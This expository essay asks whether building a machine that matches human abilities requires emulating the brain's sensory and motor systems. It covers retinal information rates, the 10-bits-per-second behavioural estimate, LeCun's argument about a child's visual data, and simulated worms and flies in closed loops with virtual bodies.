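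Measured rates are lower than the ceiling. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig ganglion cells and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. The guinea-pig and rabbit rates in the table come from *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, and the mouse rate comes from *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*. For each animal, the last column shows how much a human optic nerve would carry if each of its million fibres sent information at the same rate as that animal's cells.

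| Cells | Bits per second per cell | Total for one human eye |
|---|---|---|
| Human cones, capacity | 270 | 1.6 billion |
| Human optic nerve, ceiling | 100 | 100 million |
| Guinea pig, briskly responding cells | 21 | 21 million |
| Guinea pig, sluggish cells | 13 | 13 million |
| Awake mouse | 7.5 | 7.5 million |
| Rabbit, flashing spots | 1.8 to 3.0 | 1.8 to 3 million |

The rabbit figure is low at least partly because a flashing spot contains very little information for a cell to transmit. The other figures are within about a factor of two of Koch's 10 million, which is good agreement for numbers extrapolated from other species.

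### What a bit measures

A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. People use the unit for at least two quantities, and much of the confusion about the brain's "bandwidth" comes from mixing them up.

One is capacity, the most that a channel could carry. For a neuron this depends on how finely the receiving cell can time its spikes. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives a formula for neurons that fire rarely compared with that time resolution:

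maximum bits per spike ≈ log₂(e ÷ (r × Δt))

Here r is the firing rate, Δt is the time resolution and e is about 2.718. If a neuron fires five times per second, each spike could carry about 9 bits to a receiver that can time spikes to the nearest millisecond, but the same spikes could carry fewer than 6 bits each to one that can time them only to the nearest 10 milliseconds.

The other quantity is the information that the spikes actually carry about the stimulus. To measure it, experimenters show the same stimulus many times. Any variation between the repeats is noise, and they subtract it from the total:

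information = (entropy of all responses) − (entropy of responses to a repeated stimulus)

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a response. Mutual information is the entropy of responses across all stimuli minus the average entropy of responses to the same stimulus when it is repeated. It measures how much someone who saw only the spikes would learn about the stimulus.

In the mouse study, ganglion cells in retinas removed from the animal carried 2.3 bits per spike, close to the rule of thumb. Cells in awake mice carried only 0.3 bits per spike because they fired much more often (34 times per second on average) but conveyed only slightly more information per second. If human eyes behave the same way, the 100 million ceiling is roughly ten times too high for ordinary vision, and Koch's estimate is about right.

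Adding up the information from each cell also overstates the total. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* describes an attempt to reconstruct the path of a moving bar from the spikes of many salamander ganglion cells. The reconstruction improved quickly with the first cells and then levelled off, because each new cell added mostly redundant information about the bar.

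### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Most of what reaches the brain makes no difference to what a person does next. Zheng and Meister set out to measure the part that does. They work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a task, use that to calculate the information in the actual outcome, and divide by the time it took. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which corresponds to about 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

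The typist's rate might be limited by slow fingers, but other tasks separate perception from movement. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 65 bits, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. That gives 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Rates across all the tasks range from about 5 bits per second in simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

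"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" divides a sensory input of about 10⁹ bits per second by a behavioral output of about 10 bits per second and calls the ratio, 100 million, the sifting number. The ratio depends on where one measures the input. The 10⁹ figure is the capacity of the cones, and most of that information never leaves the eye. With Koch's estimate for the optic nerve, the ratio is about a million. The retina therefore accounts for a factor of 100, and the remaining ratio is still enormous and unexplained.

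The lower number is also open to dispute. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University who later published a reply to the paper with Andrew Pruszynski, told the New York Times that it left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said in Zimmer (2024), though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, puts a number on posture. It counts 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times per second:

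14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This estimate is too high as a measure of information because it treats the joints as independent. When a person walks, you can largely predict the position of one knee from the other. Estimating a typist's output by counting the keys on the keyboard makes the same mistake, because it ignores the regularities of English. But even a tenth of the figure would be several times 10 bits per second for posture alone.

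*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how both sides could be right. The measure counts turning one face of a Rubik's cube as a single choice. Gripping the cube, coordinating the fingers and correcting for a slip involve fast, precise signals, but the measure does not count these signals because they all serve the same choice. Trained movements, the spinal cord and feedback from the hand fill in the details. Jiang adds that the measurements do not show whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain without reaching behaviour.

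The low figure doesn't make a brain model easier to build. The 10 bits that will matter can't be identified in advance, so a system has to process enough of the input to find them. A low output rate also doesn't imply that little computation went into it, since a chess move takes only a few bits to write down however long the player thought about it.

### Combining sight and touch

Different senses often provide information about the same property. Someone holding a cup can both see and feel how wide it is. Ernst (2006) gives two advantages of having both senses. One can substitute for the other when it is missing or degraded, and an estimate that uses both can be more reliable than one based on either alone.

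How much weight should each sense get? If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, and there is no prior reason to expect one size over another, the most precise estimate weights each sense by the inverse of its variance (its standard deviation squared):

weight of vision = (1/σ²ᵥ) ÷ (1/σ²ᵥ + 1/σ²ₜ)

combined variance = (σ²ᵥ × σ²ₜ) ÷ (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₜ)

Here σᵥ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the estimates from vision and touch. If they are 1 and 2 millimetres, the weight of vision is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the weight of touch is 0.2. The combined variance is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the combined standard deviation is 0.89 millimetres, slightly less than for vision alone. If the cup looks 80 millimetres wide and feels 85, the best estimate is 81 millimetres.

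Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule. Observers judged the height of a simulated ridge about 55 millimetres high. They saw it as a stereoscopic image in a mirror and felt it through two force-feedback devices, one for the thumb and one for the index finger. Because the ridge was simulated, the experimenters could make its visible and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. They could also make vision less reliable by scattering the image's dots in depth.

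They first measured each sense separately. Observers could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch. By sight, they could detect 4% when the image was clean but needed a difference of 20% when it was noisiest. The rule predicts from these thresholds that when people use both senses at once, the weight of vision should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases. The observers' judgments came close to the predictions. They could also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, again by about the predicted amount. The noise changed randomly from trial to trial, so the observers must have adjusted the weights within the one second each ridge was presented for.

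A brain could do this without calculating any variances. Ernst and Banks describe two groups of neurons, one for vision and one for touch, in which each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear signal produces a narrow peak of activity across its group, and an unclear signal produces a broad one. Multiplying the two patterns point by point gives a new peak that lies closer to the narrower one, consistent with the rule. This is only a proposal, because the experiment measured people's judgments rather than the activity of their neurons.

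In the experiment, the two heights never differed by more than 11%. When two senses disagree by much more, it may be sensible to ignore one of them, and the rule's fixed average would then be wrong. The brain also appears to keep the separate estimates. *Combining Sensory Information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002) describes fusion as mandatory within a sense but not between senses.

Combining two estimates this way takes little computing power, only a handful of arithmetic operations. Engineers have used the same weighting for decades in the Kalman filter, a standard method for merging readings from a vehicle's sensors. A machine can therefore match this part of human perception without modeling the neurons that perform it in people.

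### Matching signals in time and space

In the experiment, the seen ridge and the felt ridge were in the same place at the same moment, which made it easy for the observers' brains to match them. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the studies that found nearly optimal combination used stimuli that coincided in space. Outside the laboratory, a brain first has to work out which signals belong together.

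Each sense encodes location in its own coordinates. The retina gives the position of an image relative to the direction of gaze, the ears locate a sound relative to the head, and the hand's position depends on the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. Suppose a cup appears 10 degrees to the right of where someone is looking, while their eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left. The cup is then 10 degrees to the left of where their head is pointing. This calculation is simple, but it requires a signal for eye position, and the result changes several times per second as the eyes move. Jiang describes one source of such a signal, called corollary discharge. When the brain commands an eye movement, it also sends a signal about the command to sensory circuits, so perception can allow for the shift.

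Signals from a single event can also reach the brain at different times, which makes them harder to combine. Sound from ten metres away arrives about 30 milliseconds after the light. The ear converts sound into nerve signals in about a millisecond, while the retina takes tens of milliseconds to respond to light, which partly cancels the light's lead. Signals from a touch on the toe have much further to travel than signals from a touch on the face. People still perceive most such events as single events.

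Engineers solve these problems by calibrating their sensors and time-stamping every reading. A brain has no time stamps, and its corrections presumably lie in the delays along particular axons, the strengths of particular synapses and signals about the position of the eyes, head and limbs. An emulation would make the same corrections only if it reproduced these details and if its eyes and ears had the delays that the original brain had learned to expect. A camera and microphone with different delays could put the emulation's sight and hearing out of sync, at least until it adapted.

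### From camera to spikes

The size of the sensory stream should not make a brain hard to emulate, because the stream is easy to transmit and small beside the model's internal traffic. An ordinary network link carries a billion bits per second, and data centres routinely use links many times faster. Two optic nerves with a million fibres each, all firing at 50 spikes per second, deliver 10⁸ spikes per second. By Carlsmith's count, spikes arrive at the brain's synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ times per second, at least 100,000 times as often.

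Producing the right spikes is harder. A camera outputs the brightness and colour of each pixel, while the brain receives trains of spikes from about a million ganglion cells per eye. To replace the eye, a modeller has to know each cell's type, which part of the visual field it responds to, how it responds to patterns and changes, and how it adapts to the light, and then calculate when it would fire. The timing of the spikes matters as well as their average rate. Zheng and Meister note that a single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of its preferred feature to within a millisecond. *Information processing in the LGN*, a study in cats of the relay that receives the optic nerve's signals, found that a cell's firing rate and the information it transmits can vary quite differently, because spike timing carries some of the information.

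The retina's many millions of neurons belong to only about 100 types, and the cells of each type repeat across the retina in a regular pattern. A modeller may therefore need one good description per type and a map of where the cells are, rather than a separate description of every neuron. But a model fitted to recordings from isolated retinas would send the brain signals unlike those it normally receives, because ganglion cells in isolated tissue had lower baseline firing rates and responded more slowly than those in awake mice.

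Retinal implants come closest to a real test. In some forms of blindness the photoreceptors die but the ganglion cells survive, and surgeons have implanted electrodes that stimulate those cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister call this approach altogether unsuccessful because the patients remained legally blind after decades of work. Each electrode tends to activate a cluster of cells regardless of their type, including cells that would normally signal opposite things. A newer implant, PRIMA, has done better. In a trial published in 2025, most patients who completed a year with it could read more letters on an eye chart. It stimulates cells earlier in the retina, mainly bipolar cells, so the surviving circuits still do part of the encoding.

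Cochlear implants show that sensory encoding need not always be accurate. They stimulate the hearing nerve through roughly 12 to 22 electrodes, in place of the thousands of sensory cells in a healthy ear. Most adults who receive one can understand speech in quiet surroundings after some weeks or months of practice, as their brains learn to interpret the crude signal. A brain model could do the same only if its synapses could change, which the minimal standard for emulation does not require. A model with less ability to learn needs inputs that imitate the original senses more faithfully.

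Copying a brain therefore requires reproducing how it encodes sensory input, which takes measurement and modelling more than computing power. Even with the demanding neural networks that Carlsmith considered for the retina, two eyes would need at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a fifth of what he thinks is probably enough for the whole brain.

A system that only has to do a person's work doesn't need such an encoder. It can take pixels directly, as image classifiers do. For blind patients, Zheng and Meister similarly propose having a computer recognise the objects and people in a scene and describe them aloud, instead of sending a camera image into the optic nerve. By 2018, Liu and colleagues had built a practical device of this kind, which provides much of the practical benefit of sight without reproducing any neural spikes.

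### LeCun's data argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, draws a different conclusion from the size of the sensory stream. He is concerned with learning. Language models train almost entirely on text, he argues, while a child learns how the world works mostly by watching it, and the child receives a vast amount of data. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. With two million optic nerve fibres carrying one byte per second each, the total is:

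(16,000 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (2 million fibres) × (1 byte per second) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun's figures have changed over time. An earlier version, reposted by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, assumes 10 bytes per second for each fibre and gives a total of 10¹⁵ bytes, which LeCun said was 50 times as much data as the biggest language models had seen. He used the same total in a podcast interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. More recently, as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he gave about one megabyte per second for the optic nerve and about 10¹⁴ bytes for both the child and a large model. The child takes in that much in four years, while a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's text.

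The lower rate of one byte (8 bits) per second fits the measurements better, since it is close to the 7.5 bits per second recorded in awake mice. The higher rate of ten bytes (80 bits) per second is almost four times the average for even the brisker guinea-pig cells.

By the lower figure, the largest training sets now contain as much data as the child has taken in. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. If only the amount of data mattered, models trained on that much should already know as much about the physical world as a four-year-old. LeCun denies that they do, so his argument must depend on the kind of data rather than the amount.

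Critics reply that visual data is highly redundant. A child who looks at a room for a minute receives nearly the same image over and over. According to the figures in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025), raw high-definition video takes about 50 million bits per frame, or 1.5 billion bits per second at 30 frames per second, yet software can compress it to about 8 million bits per second with no loss that most viewers notice. Redundancy reduces the 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes by less than this example suggests, because the retina has already removed much of it before the signal reaches the optic nerve. Text is redundant too. A character usually takes a byte of storage but carries about one bit of information, so the model's total would also shrink, by a factor of about eight.

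LeCun answers that redundancy is an advantage. In self-supervised learning, the method behind language models, a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest. This works only because the parts are related. A file of random digits has no redundancy, so a system could learn only that it was random. He is right that redundancy helps, but counting bytes can't settle the argument for either side, because how much a system learns depends on which regularities the data contains and whether the system can find them.

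Learning from video has proved difficult, as LeCun himself stresses. He explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine exactly what will come into view, and a system that has to predict every pixel produces a blurred average, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each scene into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail and makes its predictions about that description.

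A child may retain only a tiny fraction of this data. At 10 bits per second, 16,000 waking hours come to about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously from everything it sees, using the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed, but learning that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. However, edge directions are among the simplest regularities in a visual scene, and the calculation doesn't cover how a child learns that cups fall, that water pours or that a ball behind a sofa still exists. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between 72 megabytes and 10¹⁴ bytes.

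Raw sensory data is not scarce. At 8 million bits per second, 16,000 hours of video take up about 58 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His argument implies that developers need better ways for machines to learn from sensory data, but it gives no reason to think that they need to copy a brain.

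### People born blind

A child born completely blind receives none of the 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in LeCun's estimate. Such children still learn to speak, reason and plan, and as adults they work as lawyers, scientists and programmers. So human intelligence does not require vision, even though vision is the largest sensory stream most children receive.

Hearing takes in much less data than sight. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, an internet forum post, estimates that CD-quality stereo sound, which covers roughly the full range of human hearing, takes 1.4 million bits per second. Over 16,000 hours this is about 10¹³ bytes, less than a tenth of LeCun's visual figure. Words are a far smaller part of this. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words per minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words in four years, and considers this a large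 overestimate. Qwen3's training data contains roughly 250,000 times as many. Blind children learn language from a similar number of words to sighted children, which suggests that sight isn't what makes it possible to learn from so few.

Blind children even learn words for seeing. In a 1985 book, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl of about three who raised her hands when told to "look up". Blindfolded sighted children of the same age tilted their heads back. The girl had worked out that "look", when applied to her, meant to explore with the hands.

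Blind people also know a good deal about how things look. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth to sort and rank animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour, and compared them with sighted adults. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to describe, so the blind adults had probably not learned about animals' appearance mainly from descriptions. Kim and her colleagues concluded that the blind adults inferred an animal's appearance from other facts, such as its kind and habitat.

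This evidence does not show that text alone is enough. A blind child still has touch, hearing, balance and a body to explore with. The same forum post assumes that 4 million touch receptors each send 8 bits per second, which comes to 4 megabytes per second, twice LeCun's figure for both optic nerves. That is an upper bound, since many receptors share a nerve fibre and most of the skin senses nothing new at any moment. But a blind child may still learn through touch much of what other children learn through sight about solid objects and space.

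Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand at a few letters per second. Because she could see and hear before then, her case is weaker evidence than the cases of people born without a sense.

Blind children also start with a brain that evolved in animals that could see. It may come with some expectations about space and objects that a machine has to learn from data. The human genome limits how detailed these expectations can be, because it holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes, and Zheng and Meister estimate that only a small fraction of it could affect brain development. But a short set of instructions can make later learning much faster, so the inherited contribution could still be important.

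## Moving a body: the loop between brain, muscles and senses

A blind child learns about objects largely by handling them, and what the child feels depends on where the hand moves. Movement and sensation form a loop in which each action changes the sensory input that shapes the next action. The critic holds that running this loop is a large part of what a brain does, so a computer that only matches the brain's computing power cannot yet steer a body.

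### From command to correction

When someone lifts a cup, the loop has five stages:

1. Command: the brain sends spikes down the spinal cord to motor neurons, the cells whose axons run out to the muscles.
2. Force: each spike makes some of the muscle's fibres contract briefly. The total force depends on how many motor neurons fire and how fast, and also on the muscle's length and how quickly it is shortening.
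3. Movement: the forces turn the joints. How far the arm moves depends on its own weight and on how full the cup is.
4. Feedback: sensors in the muscles respond to stretch, sensors in the tendons respond to tension, and the skin responds if the cup starts to slip. The eyes add information a little later.
5. Correction: if the cup is heavier than expected, the arm rises too slowly, and the nervous system increases the command.

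The same command doesn't always produce the same movement. If an experimenter recorded every spike that reached the arm while it lifted an empty cup, then replayed those spikes with a full cup, the cup would rise less or not at all. To show that a brain model controls movement, researchers therefore need to connect it to a real or simulated body that responds to its commands, rather than just have it produce a fixed list of them.

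### Acting on old information

The loop is slow. The nerve fibres to and from the muscles carry spikes at roughly 50 to 100 metres per second, so a signal from the foot needs about 20 milliseconds or more to reach the brain. A reflex through the spinal cord starts to correct a stretched arm muscle after about 25 milliseconds, but a correction that depends on sight usually takes well over 100. The muscle then needs tens of milliseconds to build force. If a hand moves at one metre per second and the brain's visual information is 100 milliseconds old, the hand is 10 centimetres past where the brain sees it.

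A controller that acts on old information tends to overcorrect, as people do with a shower whose hot water arrives several seconds after they turn the tap. In the simplest mathematical version, the controller moves the limb back towards its target at a speed proportional to the last error it sensed:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here x is the limb's distance from the target, k is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay. The limb settles without overshooting only if k × τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If k × τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, the limb swings back and forth in ever larger arcs. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the strongest correction that avoids overshooting is about 2.5 per second, while a delay of 30 milliseconds allows about 12. A real arm also has inertia, which makes it harder to control, but a shorter delay still allows much stronger corrections.

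Prediction gets around part of the delay. The brain knows which commands it has just sent, so it can estimate where the limb is now:

estimated position = last sensed position + movement expected from the commands sent since then

Engineers call the part of a controller that makes this estimate a forward model. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi found strong evidence that people learn something like one. They had people reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed the hand off course, with a force that depended on the hand's speed. The reaches curved at first and straightened with practice. When the robot stopped pushing, the reaches curved the other way, so people must have been compensating for the push in advance.

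An emulation would inherit predictions that fit the original body. If its new arms were longer, heavier or slower to respond, its movements would miss their targets until it learned to adjust, if it could learn at all. It would also have to run in real time to control a mechanical body, because a dropped cup falls at the same speed however slowly the computer runs. The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex runs up to 32 times slower than real time, although a simulated body could be slowed down to match.

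### Movement without the brain

The spinal cord handles part of the loop by itself. In 1911 the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown cut the spinal cords of cats, along with the nerves carrying sensation from their hind legs, and found that the leg muscles could still contract in the alternating rhythm of walking. Neuroscientists call the circuits that produce such rhythms central pattern generators. With training, cats with cut spinal cords can walk on a treadmill with their hind legs and adjust their steps to the speed of the belt. The human cord seems to depend more on the brain, since people with a complete spinal injury do not usually recover walking in this way.

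*A big step forward for motor control in Drosophila* (Erginkaya and Ache, 2024) uses a trip to the supermarket to illustrate how the brain and spinal cord share control of movement. The brain decides whether to buy a mango, while the spinal cord places the feet and sets the muscle forces. This describes walking fairly well but is too simple for skilled human hand movements, which rely heavily on the cortex. Fruit flies divide the work similarly. Their ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, controls 108 muscles that move 30 joints across six legs, plus four power muscles and 13 steering muscles for each wing. According to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, the cord's circuits must decode commands from the brain, adjust them to feedback from the limbs, and coordinate body parts to within milliseconds.

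*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes the wiring of one female fly's brain and nerve cord together. The map includes 1,316 descending neurons, which mainly carry signals from the brain to the cord, and 1,849 ascending neurons, which mainly carry signals back. Using only this wiring, the team estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other. They simulated a steady signal in one neuron and let it spread. Each receiving neuron added up its inputs, with each input weighted by its share of that neuron's synapses. The team used the logarithm of the final response as an influence score.

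Most of the neurons that control the fly's muscles and organs received their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. For example, when the pharynx, or throat, moves, its sensors respond, and they have the strongest influence on the motor neurons that moved it. Weaker connections join these local loops. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the pharynx, so a crop that filled too quickly could limit swallowing.

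Some loops pass through the brain. When a surface looms ahead, a descending neuron called DNp10 helps trigger landing, and its connections suggest that it extends the legs. An ascending neuron that receives signals from the legs can inhibit DNp10, which would stop the extension once the feet touch down.

We would expect this pattern if short delays matter, but it comes from anatomy, not recordings. A high score mostly means that two neurons are only a few connections apart, and the score ignores whether a synapse excites or inhibits. The team could identify the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses they detected. Erginkaya and Ache make the general point that a connectome maps possible routes, and that only measurements of activity show which ones signals take.

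The same wiring shows that the fly's brain steers with more than a few simple commands. The fly has more descending neurons than the 1,031 neurons the team counted controlling its muscles, glands and organs. Most descending neurons can influence several body parts. The centres for learning and navigation have little direct influence on the muscles and seem to supervise particular actions through a small number of descending neurons.

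Leaving the spinal cord out of a human emulation would save very little computing. In 2018 Jami Bahney and Christopher von Bartheld estimated that the human spinal cord has about 200 million neurons, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the brain's total. But the modeller would then need another way to turn the brain's commands into muscle activity, which the cord's circuits normally do.

### The cerebellum's 69 billion neurons

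The cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, helps time and coordinate movements. Many neuroscientists think it contains forward models, partly because people with cerebellar damage overshoot when they reach for things. The cerebellum also contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues dissolved the brains of four men into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei, and counted samples under a microscope.

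| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | Under 1% | 8% |

The sample was only four brains, but the cerebellum's much larger share of the neurons does not depend on the exact totals. An emulation might therefore be able to omit four fifths of the neurons by leaving out the cerebellum.

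A few people have lived without a cerebellum. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven, and she had never run or jumped. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words somewhat and had a mild mental impairment, but she was married and had a daughter. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein reviewed older claims that people without a cerebellum moved normally, and found that the people in question did have problems with movement.

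Her brain had developed without a cerebellum, so other regions had decades to take over some of its work. Deleting the cerebellum from an emulation of an ordinary adult would be more like a sudden injury. Damage to an adult's cerebellum typically causes clumsy, wavering movements and slurred speech, and in 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman also described problems with planning, language, spatial reasoning and emotion. The emulation would also lose whatever skills the person had stored there. It would have only 20% of the brain's neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a whole brain requires 90%.

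Deleting the cerebellum would also save less computing power than one would expect from its number of neurons. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four main inputs each. The cerebellum model that ran on the K computer had 5.4 trillion synapses, which is about 5% of the brain's total on the lowest estimate and 0.5% on the highest. Deleting the cerebellum would therefore cut the part of Carlsmith's estimate that depends on neurons by 80%, but the part that depends on spikes arriving at synapses by only a few per cent.

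The woman's case is more relevant to the necessity claim. She could talk, marry and bring up a child without 69 billion neurons that most people have, so a machine is unlikely to need a counterpart of each one to do what people do. Children with type II spinal muscular atrophy provide separate evidence. Their motor neurons degenerate early in life, and they can sit but do not learn to walk unaided. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues found intelligence in the normal range among children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy. This shows that human intelligence can develop without full control of a body, but not that a mind could develop with no movement at all, because these children could still speak, look around and usually use their hands to some extent.

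### Closing the loop in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons, which makes it the easiest animal to model along with its body. Even so, early models lacked sensory feedback. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built detailed models of the neurons and body, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals passed only from the neurons to the muscles. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) added feedback by letting outside forces on the body change neural activity. Its model used the wiring of 279 neurons and converted their activity into muscle forces and body postures.

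BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, is the most detailed closed-loop worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss. It has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles and is built from 3,341 small tetrahedra. The simulation of its movement through a simplified fluid runs at 30 frames per second, fast enough to watch in real time. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

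The model's brain has been only partly matched to a real one. The team checked just five neurons individually against electrical recordings, and assigned values to the others according to their function. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of model neurons rose and fell together about as much as it does in recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the model's correlations typically differed from the recorded ones by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team did not hold the synapses strictly to the known neurotransmitters, so a model synapse may excite a cell that the real one inhibits. The deletion tests show that the model's movement depends on its network, but not that a real worm would respond in the same way. The model also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, which leaves it well short of the 90% threshold.

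### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly followed taste cues towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, then carried on and began to eat. *The first multi behavior brain upload*, a version of the announcement on Human Progress, attributes these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious.

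Eon's engineers mostly joined together models that other scientists had published. The brain model has about 140,000 point neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, taken from a fly connectome. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, had led the work on it before anyone gave it a body. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine called MuJoCo calculates forces and contacts. The system repeats four steps:

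1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons whose role is known. Sugar on a leg or on the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart, activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of neural activity.
3. The program reads a few output neurons. Two descending neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and a motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding.
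4. Separate controllers turn these signals into joint movements. The physics engine moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and whatever the body now touches or tastes becomes the next input.

For walking, Eon slightly modified existing controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model sets the rough direction and speed, and the controllers work out how to move the six legs. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence for the brain model, because the controllers could move the legs realistically even if the brain model were wrong.

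Eon lists most of the system's shortcomings itself:

- The neurons have no dendrites or variety of ion channels, and the model infers which neurotransmitter each one uses.
- Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.
- The model calculates activity in the visual system, but this is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.
- Neurons that detect approaching objects can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body can't yet carry out an escape.
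- The interface uses a handful of descending neurons out of more than 1,000, and the model has no nerve cord.
- Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a stimulus activates a sensory neuron and how much a descending neuron changes the turning speed.
- Exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

The last of these matters most for flight. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times per second, so 15 milliseconds covers about three beats.

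The better evidence for the brain model is that sugar leads to feeding and dust leads to grooming. Shiu and colleagues had already found these links in an earlier version of the model that had no body. The 95% accuracy that Human Progress quotes for predictions of motor behaviour also comes from that version. The embodied version adds a sequence in which one behaviour interrupts another as the fly's surroundings change. Eon reports no systematic comparison of that sequence with real flies, and says its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

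### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026) described a fly body that walked with a worm's connectome in place of a fly's brain. The researchers aimed to build something that behaved well but could not be a good model of any animal.

Brunton and colleagues started with the worm's 302 neurons and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. The virtual fly had 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its legs and body. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed the mixtures into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or posture. An artificial neural network, called a decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into turning forces for 42 actuators, the motors that move the virtual legs. The researchers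 left the worm's connections unchanged and trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded it for matching the joint movements of real flies.

The sphinx walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination close to those of real flies. Activity in the worm's neurons rose and fell in regular cycles because the signals from the stepping legs did. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the worm's connectome was just a convenient network with activity rich enough for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced it.

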